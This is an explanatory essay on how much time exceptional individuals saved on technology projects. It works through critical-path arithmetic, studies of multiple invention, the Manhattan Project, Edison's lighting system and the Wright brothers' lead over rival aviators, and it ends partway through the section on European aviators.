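# Whether exceptional individuals shortened historical technology projects

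## What it means for one person to shorten a project

Writers on the history of technology often credit one exceptional person with shortening a large project by months or years. They have said this of people on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and of inventors and designers of aircraft and jet engines. Others argue that teams, industry and accumulated knowledge set the pace, and that somebody else would soon have done what the famous person did. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody could observe when the project would have finished without that person.

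*Passing of a Great Mind*, Clay Blair's 1957 Life magazine obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, says that his development of implosion speeded up the atomic bomb "by at least a full year". Implosion uses explosives to squeeze a nuclear weapon's core inward. Blair presented the figure as something von Neumann's fellow scientists knew, but did not show how it was calculated. Robert Norris makes a similar claim, without a number, about General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Meet General Groves*, Norris, who is Groves's biographer, calls it "highly unlikely" that the bomb would have been ready when it was without Groves's vision, drive and administrative ability. Similar claims are made about time lost, as when Walter Boyne, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006), blames official opposition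 for delaying Frank Whittle's jet engine by five years.

Each of these claims compares a known date with a supposed one. The bomb was ready in the summer of 1945, and Blair supposed that it would otherwise have been ready in the summer of 1946 or later. Toby Ord studied the same history in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) for what it might teach about artificial intelligence and other new technologies. He thought that several individuals had potentially shifted the date of a working bomb by up to a year or more, but conceded that we can never know for sure.

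### Terms and a worked example

Time saved is the date on which a project would have finished without a given person, minus the date on which it did finish. This definition requires choosing which event counts as finishing, and that choice can change the result. Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941, but the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* dates the first British jet fighter's entry into operation to July 1944. Someone who brought the flight forward by a year may not have brought the fighter forward at all.

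The definition also needs to specify a replacement, the person or group who would have done the work if the famous person had been absent. Usually, a colleague would have taken over, a competitor would have achieved the same result a little later, or the sponsors would have appointed the next candidate.

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and it sets the project's total length. Slack is how late a step can run before it delays the whole project.

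Suppose a project needs a special material, which takes 24 months to produce, and a design, which takes 20. Two teams work in parallel, and the product is ready when both have finished. The critical path runs through the material, so the project takes 24 months and the design has 4 months of slack. If a brilliant designer cuts 6 months from the design, it is finished at month 14, but the project still takes 24 months because the material isn't ready until then. If a brilliant chemist instead cuts 6 months from the material, it is ready at month 18, and the project ends at month 20, when the design is finished. The chemist has saved 4 months, and the critical path now runs through the design.

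The saving is smaller if a rival chemist would have had the same idea 3 months later. Assuming that a 3-month delay in the idea delays the material by 3 months, the material would have arrived at month 21 without the first chemist, instead of month 24, and the project would have finished then. With the first chemist it finished at month 20, so the saving drops to one month.

| Case | Material ready (month) | Design ready (month) | Project finishes (month) | Time saved (months) |
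|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptional person | 24 | 20 | 24 | – |
| Designer cuts 6 months from the design | 24 | 14 | 24 | 0 |
| Chemist cuts 6 months from the material, no rival | 18 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Chemist absent, rival has the idea 3 months later | 21 | 20 | 21 | 1, for the chemist when present |

In general, if the material would be ready at month M without the chemist and month m with the chemist, and the design at month D, the chemist saves max(M, D) − max(m, D) months. Because the rival affects M, the chemist can save at most 3 months, the lead over the rival, however much work the idea removes. Here, the material would have to wait 2 months for the design, so the chemist saves only 1 month.

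Savings calculated this way cannot be added together across people. If the designer and the chemist work on the same project, with no rival, it finishes at month 18, 6 months early. Without the chemist it would finish at month 24, so the chemist saved 6 months. Without the designer it would finish at month 20, so the designer saved 2. Their individual savings total 8 months, but the project gained only 6. Several biographers can therefore each be right about their own subject, even if the savings they report total more than the project gained.

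Many projects also have alternative routes to the same result. Ord's chart of the prerequisites for the bomb distinguishes sets of steps that must all succeed from sets in which any one is enough. The result arrives when the last step is finished if all are necessary, but when the first is finished if any one is enough. Somebody who speeds up one of two alternative routes therefore saves time only if that route finishes first, and saves no more than the time by which it beats the other. The chart rates the steps by difficulty but omits their order, so it can help identify a critical path but does not show one.

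### The Manhattan Project in outline

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. Each fission releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, and such a chain reaction might drive a power plant or a bomb.

An atomic bomb could be made from either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium has to be made. A nuclear reactor, called a "pile" during the war, converts some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract.

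American government support began in October 1939 with a grant of $6,000 for uranium and graphite, as Shoji Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, recounts, and stayed small for three years. By Ord's figures the United States spent about $15 million up to the autumn of 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the three years after it, once the Army had put Groves in charge. The work then had four main sites:

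- Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's group achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942.
- Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium-235.
- Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium in reactors that the DuPont company built.
- Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs.

Oak Ridge took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's money, Hanford 20% and Los Alamos 4%. Ord warns that such figures understate the difficulty of the scientific work, since scientists were cheap to hire but very hard to find.

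Los Alamos worked on two bomb designs, the gun and implosion. The gun design fires one piece of material into another. It suited uranium, and the laboratory at first planned to use it for plutonium too. Then measurements showed that reactor-made plutonium would start to react before the pieces had fully come together. According to the US Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*, Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944, which left implosion as the only way to use Hanford's plutonium.

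The laboratory tested an implosion device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Mark Chadwick notes in *The Manhattan Project Nuclear Science and Technology Development at Los Alamos* that this test, Trinity, was the world's first nuclear explosion. A uranium gun bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium implosion bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August.

Saving a year on implosion would have brought Trinity and Nagasaki forward by a year. It is much less clear that it would have brought Hiroshima forward by even a day, because that bomb used a gun design and uranium rather than implosion and plutonium. Los Alamos froze the gun design in February 1945, more than five months before the bomb was used, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Some of that interval must have gone on making parts and preparing for delivery, but there was still slack, so a physicist who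 had perfected the gun a few months earlier would probably have saved no time.

### Four ways to save time

Ord divides the work on the bomb into "insight", the sudden progress that highly talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that comes from money and labour. A finer division helps in judging individuals, because people save time in different ways.

Insight is seeing a solution, or a better statement of the problem, that others had missed. It supplies a missing step and saves the time until someone else would have seen the same thing. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, and only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, is known to have thought of it in the next five years. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Oppenheimer in California all arrived at the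 idea independently within about a week, according to Ord. Historians call this a multiple, or simultaneous invention. Szilard's lead of more than five years had shrunk to almost nothing by the time anyone knew of a reaction to which the idea could be applied.

Calculation means working out quantitatively whether and how a known idea will perform, which saves trials. In Blair's story about von Neumann's missile work in the 1950s, a physicist from an aircraft company brought him a plan several hundred pages long that had taken eight months to produce. Von Neumann leafed through it, jotted down a few figures and said that it would not work. The company spent two months re-evaluating the plan and came to the same conclusion. If the story is accurate, taking his word would have saved those two months, and without him the company might have gone on to build what it had planned. Blair does not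 say whether any of this lay on the critical path of the missile programme.

Advocacy is persuading those who control money and people to start or enlarge a project. It saves time through an earlier start, though part of that time can be lost waiting for knowledge. The atomic bomb project spent more than a hundred times as much after full commitment as before it, but committing a year sooner would have produced a bomb a year sooner only if the project could have used the money. Chemists in California first isolated plutonium in early 1941, so a crash programme in 1940 would have been paying for plutonium plants before anyone had a sample to study.

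Management is choosing, staffing, supplying and coordinating the work once it is under way. A good manager reduces the time that steps spend waiting for parts, people or decisions. A manager with enough money can also try alternatives at the same time instead of one after another, as the Manhattan Project did with its methods for separating uranium. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2001), Norris argued that the literature exaggerates the role of the scientists and neglects the industrial, engineering, military and administrative side.

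It is especially hard to judge how a manager's replacement would have done, because some of a manager's power comes with the post. Norris lists the unqualified support of the President, unlimited funds from the Treasury and the freedom to recruit any scientist or engineer he needed among the resources Groves could draw on. Another general in the same post would presumably have had much of that. Groves himself shortened the project only to the extent that he used those powers better than the other general would have.

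### Evidence for a finish that never happened

All five major powers tried to develop an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Ord treats this as something of a natural experiment. If a programme without someone like Fermi or Groves stalled at a point where the American one progressed, that is some evidence that the person mattered. But the programmes also differed in many other ways. About half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated, and the Soviet project became a low priority for its government after Germany invaded in 1941. The programmes were not independent either. The British and American programmes effectively merged, and spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed American findings to the Soviet Union. By Ord's account, Soviet physicists believed that a reactor needed enriched uranium until they learned otherwise through espionage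 in 1943. The date of the first Soviet test is therefore a poor guide to how long a country would have needed without access to the American work.

Another kind of evidence is the state of the work before the person arrived. According to the Department of Energy's history, when von Neumann visited Los Alamos late in 1943, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer was testing implosion in relative obscurity because his superior, Deke Parsons, had given it low priority. This makes an outsider's push look valuable. But the state of the work at one moment doesn't show how fast it was moving, or whether somebody already on the site would have taken it up by the spring.

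Sometimes a later event would have forced the same choice anyway. The failure of the plutonium gun in July 1944, well under a year after von Neumann's visit, would have obliged Los Alamos to concentrate on implosion even if he had never come. This evidence is better than most because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of von Neumann. It limits how long the decision could have been delayed, but the project's completion could have been delayed by a different amount. A laboratory that took implosion seriously only in July 1944 would have lacked the preceding months of experiments. Catching up might have taken longer than those months, or less time if the laboratory had put more people on the problem.

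Participants' testimony is the most vivid evidence but probably the least reliable. In an interview recorded in 1996 for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller said that he and von Neumann put the case for implosion to Oppenheimer one morning and that it became the laboratory's "number one priority". The Department of Energy's history similarly records that Oppenheimer was excited and assigned the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to perfect the method. But it dates implosion's change from "intriguing possibility" to necessity, and the major reorganisation of the laboratory, to the summer of 1944. Teller was speaking more than fifty years later, about a friend and a meeting he had taken part in.

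Some testimony is even weaker. In *A battle we need not have fought*, Nicholas Jones reports that the German jet pioneer Hans von Ohain told Whittle that earlier British backing would have prevented the Battle of Britain. Jones heard this from Whittle over dinner, and the remark flattered Whittle.

Official statements can also distort credit. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, announced that the bomb was "largely due" to Oppenheimer's genius and leadership. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *General Groves invented the atomic bomb, not Oppenheimer* (2026) argues that this was propaganda, meant to make a terrible weapon more acceptable. Even if that was not the motive, a wartime press statement does not measure how much Oppenheimer contributed.

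The choice of which people to examine is also biased. Ord says his own list of influential individuals leans towards those whose actions were easy to observe and those who turned out to have large effects. A physicist who would have solved implosion in 1944, had von Neumann not come, left no achievement for a historian to find.

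## Great inventors and technological systems

There is little direct evidence of how a project would have gone without a particular person, so judgements about how much time that person saved often rest on a general view of where inventions come from. Some historians start with exceptional individuals, while others start with the knowledge, demand and equipment that all the inventors of a period share. When dating a project, they differ mainly in how soon they would expect someone else to have taken the person's place.

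### The heroic account

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle gave the heroic account its best-known form in his 1840 lectures, *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*. He held that the history of the world was at bottom the history of its great men. His heroes were mostly prophets, poets and rulers, not engineers. He considered the objection that a great man is only a product of his time, and that the same conditions would have produced another in his place. Carlyle answered that people in many ages had called for a great man and had not found one. If he was right, a replacement might never come, and there would be no upper limit on the time one person could save.

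Carlyle offered no measurements to support his great-man theory. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later looked for some by comparing Napoleon's military record with those of his contemporaries. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that Carlyle's theory and Tolstoy's opposing view, which credits the spirit of the times, each accounted for a significant part of the variation in success.

The classic evidence on inventions is in *The Sources of Invention* (1958), by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. Jewkes and his colleagues compiled histories of some sixty inventions, most from the twentieth century, and attributed more than half to individuals rather than to corporate research. Many economists at the time believed that the laboratories of large firms had taken over from the independent inventor.

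This is good evidence against the idea that only large organisations invent. It is weaker evidence about whether individuals saved time, because it shows who made an invention but not who would have made it next. The book presents the jet engine as the work of individuals, but two of them, Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, worked on it independently.

### The case for inevitability

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. They found these cases, dating from 1420 to 1901, by searching biographies, letters and notebooks (Kelly 2010). Five men had claims to the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad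 inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they answered that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

In 1935, S. Colum Gilfillan described invention as a long accumulation of small changes. He estimated that an invention took on average 24 years to get from the first working machine or patent to practical use, another 14 to reach commercial success and another 12 to reach important use. Building the first machine two years sooner would not shorten the whole process if a later stage still had to wait for cheaper steel or better fuel.

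The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He added that this theory was itself a multiple discovery, since many people had arrived at it independently. He listed among them Samuel Smiles, the Victorian biographer who did much to make heroes of engineers.

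A discovery that only one person makes is a singleton. Merton argued in a 1961 paper that many singletons would have become multiples if the first announcement had not stopped other people's work. He still thought that genius made a difference. He and Elinor Barber had found that the physicist Lord Kelvin testified to making at least 32 multiple discoveries, and that it took a large number of other scientists to duplicate them. In Merton's view, a genius does alone what many lesser scientists would eventually have done between them. The genius could therefore save a lot of time, since the others might have taken years longer.

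### Edison's electric lighting

Thomas Hughes gave a different systems account in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany. He focused on how a whole technological system grew more than on who first had an idea. Such a system includes firms, skills, laws and supplies as well as machines, and an improvement to one part may be useless until the others improve too.

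Hughes's central example is Thomas Edison's lighting system. In late 1878 Edison set out to sell electric light from a central station at a price that could compete with gas. He needed generators, mains under the streets, meters and lamps, as well as investors and the city's permission to dig. His calculations with the physicist Francis Upton showed that copper for the mains would cost too much. Hughes calls a lagging component of this kind a reverse salient, a military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind.

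Engineers then have to turn the reverse salient into a problem they can solve, which Hughes calls a critical problem. Edison could not make copper cheap, but he could reduce the amount he needed by changing the lamp. The power a lamp consumes equals the square of the current multiplied by the lamp's resistance. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm therefore draws 10 amperes, while one with a resistance of 100 ohms draws only 1 ampere. Power lost in the wires also rises with the square of the current. For the same loss, the wires to the 100-ohm lamp can have 100 times the resistance, so they need only a hundredth of the copper. Edison's critical problem was therefore to find a thin, durable filament of high resistance.

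Edison's laboratory had a promising carbon filament in October 1879. His first permanent central station in New York, at Pearl Street, began service in September 1882. In between, his companies manufactured generators and lamps, laid the mains and dealt with the city. Finding the filament six months earlier would have opened the station sooner only if it had let that other work start earlier or go faster.

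A reverse salient, in Hughes's sense, is a component whose performance or cost holds back the system. It is often on the critical path, the sequence of tasks that determines how long a project takes, because nobody can complete a useful system until the lagging part is good enough. But a reverse salient that takes a month to correct may delay the project less than a routine building that takes two years.

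The reverse salient also moves as a system grows. Edison's low-voltage direct current could serve customers economically only within about a mile of the station. A three-wire arrangement further reduced the copper needed but did not remove the limit. Alternating current did, because transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it for use. George Westinghouse's company built a rival system around it. Hughes argues more generally that a problem engineers cannot solve within an existing system may lead to a new system.

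By then direct current had acquired what Hughes calls momentum. Companies had bought the equipment, engineers had trained on it, and customers owned motors that ran on it. Utilities connected the direct and alternating current systems with converters instead of scrapping one, and some customers in New York still received direct current in 2007. Momentum makes it hard for one person to change a system's direction or pace, so an individual should have more influence when the system is new.

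Hughes nevertheless gives much credit to individuals, whom he calls system builders. Edison was one because he designed the parts to fit together and organised the businesses that made them. Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary, was another. He took charge of a Chicago electricity company in 1892, when generators that served evening lighting stood idle for much of the day. Insull sought customers such as streetcar companies, which used power at other hours, and so spread the cost of the generators over more sales. In the terms used earlier, Edison's part combined insight, calculation and management, while Insull's was mainly management.

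Someone who is easy to replace as an inventor can be hard to replace as a system builder. The Psychologist gives the usual determinist argument that the light bulb would have emerged without Edison or Joseph Swan, since Swan patented a lamp in Britain in the same year as Edison. This is persuasive about the lamp, but a replacement for Edison would also have needed to build a central-station system, which Swan was not doing. The best evidence that someone else might have built one is that a San Francisco company was already selling light from Charles Brush's arc lamps in 1879. Arc lamps were too bright for most rooms, so this shows that others could organise a central station, but not that they would soon have lit houses from one.

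### From multiples to inevitability

In his essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly writes that if discoveries were inevitable, we would expect their discoverers to be interchangeable. That is reasonable, but the argument from multiples is the converse, that if several people made the same discovery, it was bound to happen. Multiples could also arise if many discoveries depended on luck.

A more basic difficulty with the lists is deciding what counts as the same invention. According to *Multiple Discovery* (2026), critics point out that some discoveries fit the label much better than others. Swan's early lamps, for example, used thick, low-resistance carbon rods, which gave light but did not solve Edison's problem with copper. A list that enters both men under "light bulb" therefore hides the difference that mattered most to the system.

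Ogburn and Thomas list Claude de Jouffroy and Robert Fulton as claimants to the same invention, but Jouffroy ran a steamboat in France in 1783 and Fulton began his commercial service on the Hudson 24 years later, in 1807. Under the definition of time saved, such a gap is evidence of how long the world might have waited for a replacement. Even a gap of two or three years would save a wartime project a lot of time if the step was on the critical path.

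Simonton's work shows how multiples can occur even when inventions are not inevitable. Suppose many people might make a particular invention, each with a small and independent chance of success. If μ people succeed on average, the probability that exactly k succeed is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, the Poisson distribution. With μ equal to 1, out of every 100 possible inventions about 37 have no inventor in the period, 37 have one and 26 have two or more. About 42% of the 63 that somebody makes are multiples, but another 37 would have had no inventor in the period if their only inventor had done something else.

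In 1978 Simonton found that a Poisson distribution could account for almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that technical progress was largely indeterminate, and that luck was important enough to undermine the great-genius theory too. The following year he tested chance, genius and the spirit of the times against 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance fit the data best, followed by the spirit of the times. Such tests are limited because nobody can list the inventions that failed to appear. Their number has to be estimated from the shape of the distribution, and the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that all the inventions had similar chances of appearing.

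### Lemley's reply and its critics

*The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the law professor Mark Lemley (2011; published in the Michigan Law Review in 2012), makes the strongest modern case for simultaneous independent invention. Lemley says surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at about the same time. He thinks the exceptions often came from accidents. He also cites evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers.

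Lemley goes beyond listing simultaneous inventions and explains why we should expect them. New demand, or a cheaper material or component, reaches many inventors at once. Most inventions also add a small step to earlier work, so nobody can make them until that work is done, and physics permits only certain solutions. This is a good answer to the charge that simultaneous inventions are coincidences. It works best when everyone can see the same problem and the same new component, and less well when someone must first notice a problem worth solving.

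The maser, the forerunner of the laser, is an awkward case for Merton. Its scientific and technical predecessors had existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, whom the technology writer Brian Potter cites in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow independently reached the same principle at about the same time as Townes. So more than one group arrived at the maser, but long after its technical preconditions were in place. If interest in the problem was the last precondition, as Merton allows, then whoever creates that interest may save a good deal of time.

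John Howells and Ron Katznelson argued in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) that Lemley had the facts wrong on several pioneering inventions, including Watt's steam engine and Edison's lamp. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained of personal attacks and urged readers to look more closely at his critics' claims. His short account of the lamp, at least, is incomplete. He writes that Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better in a lamp William Sawyer and Albon Man had developed, but he leaves out the high resistance that made Edison's lamp suitable for his network.

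Lemley also suggests that fear of losing a patent race may make inventors work faster. If so, the runner-up would have taken longer without the winner to compete against, and the runner-up's actual completion date is too early an estimate of when the invention would otherwise have arrived. The estimate can also be too late, because a rival who was only months from finishing may stop on hearing that somebody else has succeeded, and so leave no completion date to use.

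### How often inventions have duplicates

A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out all other inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) instead started from about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 in a Wikipedia timeline. He found more than one workable description, serious attempt or success for 105 of them (55%), and at least two successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). The rates did not differ clearly between fields, and the overall rate changed little over time.

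The higher figure includes some very loose duplicates. Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor-like device in 1926, and Bell Labs patented its transistor in 1948, but Potter thinks a working version of Lilienfeld's device was almost certainly impossible with the materials of the time. The 38% is therefore the better guide to whether a replacement was available, though even that category has no limit on the time between inventors. Potter also admits that it was often hard to establish whether inventors had worked independently.

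Under Simonton's model, 38% is less decisive than it sounds, because frequent duplication is compatible with frequent failure. If every invention had the same chance, a list in which 38% had two or more inventors would imply a μ of about 0.9, and about 40% of equally feasible inventions would have had no inventor in the period. The 40% is an illustration rather than an estimate, since Potter's list consists of important inventions and his duplicates include near-successes.

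Ordinary research has far fewer duplicates. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, puts simultaneous discovery at about 2–3% of scientific papers. He estimates that at most 8% of patents are reinvented over a later decade, and an upper-bound calculation from official disputes over who invented first gives only 0.02% of applications. If somebody abandoned an idea and there were a 2–3% chance each year that another person would publish it, he calculates a 54–67% probability that nobody would do so within 20 years. Important ideas attract more people, so he also uses an illustrative rate of 10% a year, which lowers the probability to 12%.

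Even at 10% a year, the chance of a replacement would take between six and seven years to pass 50%. An idea that is very likely to arrive within a generation can still arrive too late for a particular project. But Clancy's rates come from ordinary research, and a government that pays thousands of people to work on one problem should find a replacement sooner.

Two preprints from February 2025 tried to find multiple discoveries automatically. One of them, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), examined 12,564 highly cited papers that later authors tended to cite instead of the most-cited work in those papers' own reference lists. It treated papers that displaced the same earlier work as multiple discoveries. The number of papers displacing each earlier work had a long tail, with a few works displaced by many papers, rather than a Poisson distribution. Merton's list showed the same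 pattern. Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs were still inevitable, but a long tail fits better with unequal chances, in which some discoveries have many potential makers and others very few.

Their measure can also pair discoveries that were not independent. It pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) identifies another fault. Two teams announced the same new particle in November 1974 and cited each other. Those citations alone moved one paper from the top 4% on the displacement index to the bottom 1%, so a search for high scores would miss this simultaneous discovery.

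Kim and colleagues looked for physics papers that later research had used in similar ways, then checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand. They found that 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries and 30 were cases of the same authors spreading one discovery over several papers. Because the method selected for likely simultaneous discoveries, 34 out of 80 doesn't estimate how common they are in physics as a whole. The result does suggest that when papers look like duplicates, often nobody else had made the discovery independently.

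### What each account predicts

If a strong systems view is right, a competent rival should be close behind the famous person, working on much the same solution, and the project should have to wait for a factory, a material or a power supply however early someone has the idea. If a strong individual view is right, others with similar knowledge and money should be stuck or pursuing something worse, and the rest of the project should be waiting for what that one person can provide.

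One of the two predictions can be wrong even if the other is right, since a late factory may delay a project even when the famous person had no close rival. Historians can use rivals' notebooks and patents to help estimate when someone else could have done the same work, and construction and delivery records to find what delayed the project.

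## The Wright brothers' insight and how long their lead lasted

The invention of the aeroplane is a better test of the effect of insight than most cases. Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and paid for their own experiments. They had many rivals, some of them much richer, and everybody could read the same books. Neither money nor management explains why the brothers flew first, and the dates of their rivals' flights give some idea of how long it would have taken someone else to fly without them.

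### Flight as a problem of control

When Wilbur took up the subject in 1899, he saw three problems to solve: wings, an engine and a means of control. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, he thought earlier experimenters had made a good enough start on wings, and he expected the car industry to produce a light engine by the time he needed one, so the remaining problem was control.

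An aircraft pitches when its nose rises or falls, yaws when its nose swings left or right, and rolls when one wing drops. Designers had long used elevators for pitch and rudders for yaw, but hardly anyone had tried to control roll. Most wanted a machine that would keep itself level and turn flat, like a boat. The Wrights were cyclists, used to balancing a vehicle that would otherwise fall over, and they expected a pilot to balance an aircraft too.

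Wilbur noticed that buzzards twisted their wing tips to balance. *The Wrights* recounts that in July 1899, while absent-mindedly twisting a bicycle-tube box, he saw that he could twist a pair of wings in the same way, a technique called wing warping. The side that meets the air at a steeper angle gets more lift and rises, but it also gets more drag, so the nose swings towards the raised wing, away from the intended turn. On their 1902 glider, the brothers linked a movable rudder to the warping wires to cancel that swing, which gave them control of all three axes.

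They also had to correct the lift calculations. Experimenters calculated lift as L = k S V² C, where S is the wing's area, V its speed through the air, C a number for its shape and angle, and k a constant for air pressure. The usual k was 0.005, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, and the brothers took C from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. Their 1901 glider lifted far less than the formula predicted. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested model wings of many shapes, and they came to use a k of about 0.0033. With the lower value, a wing needs about 50% more area to carry the same weight at the same speed.

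Much of the error lay in k, an eighteenth-century figure still in general use, rather than in Lilienthal's tables. Octave Chanute, a retired railway engineer who had surveyed the whole field, wrote in *Chicago, October 10, 1901* that he could find no fallacy in the Wrights' methods. He pointed out that Lilienthal had measured in natural wind, which was supposed to give higher values than still air.

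The Wrights used their wind-tunnel figures again for the propeller. They treated each blade as a wing travelling along a spiral, so that its lift became thrust, and after months of calculation they could design a propeller on paper. Theirs turned roughly three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust, which is why a home-made engine of 12 horsepower was enough.

In 1904 the Wrights' aeroplane still sometimes failed to level out after a turn, and the brothers could not work out why. Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* describes how Orville, drifting towards a thorn tree in September 1905, pushed the nose down to land and felt the wings come level. Tight turns had been slowing the lower wing until it lost its lift, and diving restored its speed. The Wrights' lead therefore came from a series of insights over six years, the last of which was partly due to luck.

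### Langley's Aerodrome

Samuel Langley had much better backing than the Wrights. He was secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum and research body, and in 1896 he had flown a large, unpiloted steam-driven model. The War Department then gave him $50,000 for a full-sized version, the Aerodrome. The Wrights had spent about $1,000 by their first powered flight. Langley's team also had the better engine, which produced 50 horsepower according to *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation*.

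A catapult on a houseboat launched Langley's Aerodrome over the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, with his assistant Charles Manly aboard. Both times it went straight into the water. Langley blamed the launching gear, but later engineers have more often blamed the structure. He had believed he only needed to enlarge his successful model. Doubling every dimension of an aircraft makes it eight times as heavy but gives its spars only four times the cross-section, so each square inch of spar carries twice the load.

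Even with a stronger frame and a clean launch, Manly would have been in trouble. The tail controlled pitch and yaw, but only the upward slope of the wings protected against rolling, and he had no gliding experience. The Wrights had made hundreds of glides before they fitted an engine. In a letter published in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur wrote that he found it odd that Langley's main difficulties had hardly troubled the brothers. Langley's funding paid for an excellent engine but left the main problem of control unsolved, though one failure can't prove that money was useless.

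### How long the lead lasted

The brothers made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The first covered 37 metres in 12 seconds and the last 260 metres in 59 seconds. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur circled a pasture outside Dayton for 38 minutes and covered 39 kilometres. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, made the first celebrated flights in Europe in the autumn of 1906. Henri Farman flew a circular kilometre near Paris in January 1908.

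| End point | The Wrights | First European to match it | Wrights' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight of over 200 metres | 17 December 1903 (260 metres, 59 seconds) | Santos-Dumont, 12 November 1906 (220 metres, about 21 seconds) | 2 years 11 months |
| Full circle | 20 September 1904 | Farman, 13 January 1908 (1 kilometre, 1 minute 28 seconds) | 3 years 4 months |
| Flight of 38 minutes | 5 October 1905 (39 kilometres) | Farman, 2 October 1908 (about 40 kilometres, 44 minutes) | 3 years |
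| Full circle before the public in Europe | 8 August 1908 (1 minute 45 seconds) | Farman, 13 January 1908 | Minus 7 months |
| Flight of 2 hours 20 minutes | 31 December 1908 (about 124 kilometres) | Pilots at Reims, August 1909 | 8 months |

Europeans were about three years behind what the Wrights could do in private. This agrees with a contemporary judgement in *Navigating the Air* that Santos-Dumont, after his flight of November 1906, was hardly as far advanced as the Wrights had been at the end of 1903. If only public flights count, the Wrights were behind the Europeans, because Wilbur did not fly in France until August 1908.

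Wilbur Wright's demonstrations near Le Mans showed that the brothers were still ahead in control. Their lead in performance lasted about another year. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel on 25 July 1909, flying for about 37 minutes, roughly as long as Wilbur had in 1905. A month later, 23 aeroplanes flew at the Reims meeting and broke all the Wrights' speed and altitude records, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed*.

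Wilbur had expected the lead to last longer. According to Invention & Technology, he wrote to Chanute in late 1906 that "no one will be able to develop a practical flyer within five years". He called Santos-Dumont's October flight only a jump. He said it would matter when somebody flew over 300 feet and landed safely in a moderate wind, which he thought was several years away. Santos-Dumont flew more than 700 feet within weeks.

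On 1 January 1908 Wilbur Wright told Chanute that he still expected rivals to need five years. He had compared Santos-Dumont's machine of 1906 with those of 1907 and seen little progress. He added that French enthusiasts had been promising for two years to overtake him within three months. Farman flew his circle twelve days later, and by October he could stay up longer than Wilbur had in 1905. As a commercial forecast, five years was more than double the actual time. But Wilbur was predicting when there would be an "independent solution", and the French had been learning about the Wrights' work since 1903.

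### How independent the Europeans were

Chanute, who had visited the Wrights' camp, lectured to the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 2 April 1903. An editors' note to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1910) translates the magazine L'Aérophile's report of the talk. According to the report, the pilot pulled two cords that warped one side of the wing and moved the rear rudder at the same time. So the Wrights' central invention was public in Paris eight months before they made a powered flight. The reporter evidently did not recognise it, because he wrote that "the essential point" was that the pilot lay down, which reduced air resistance.

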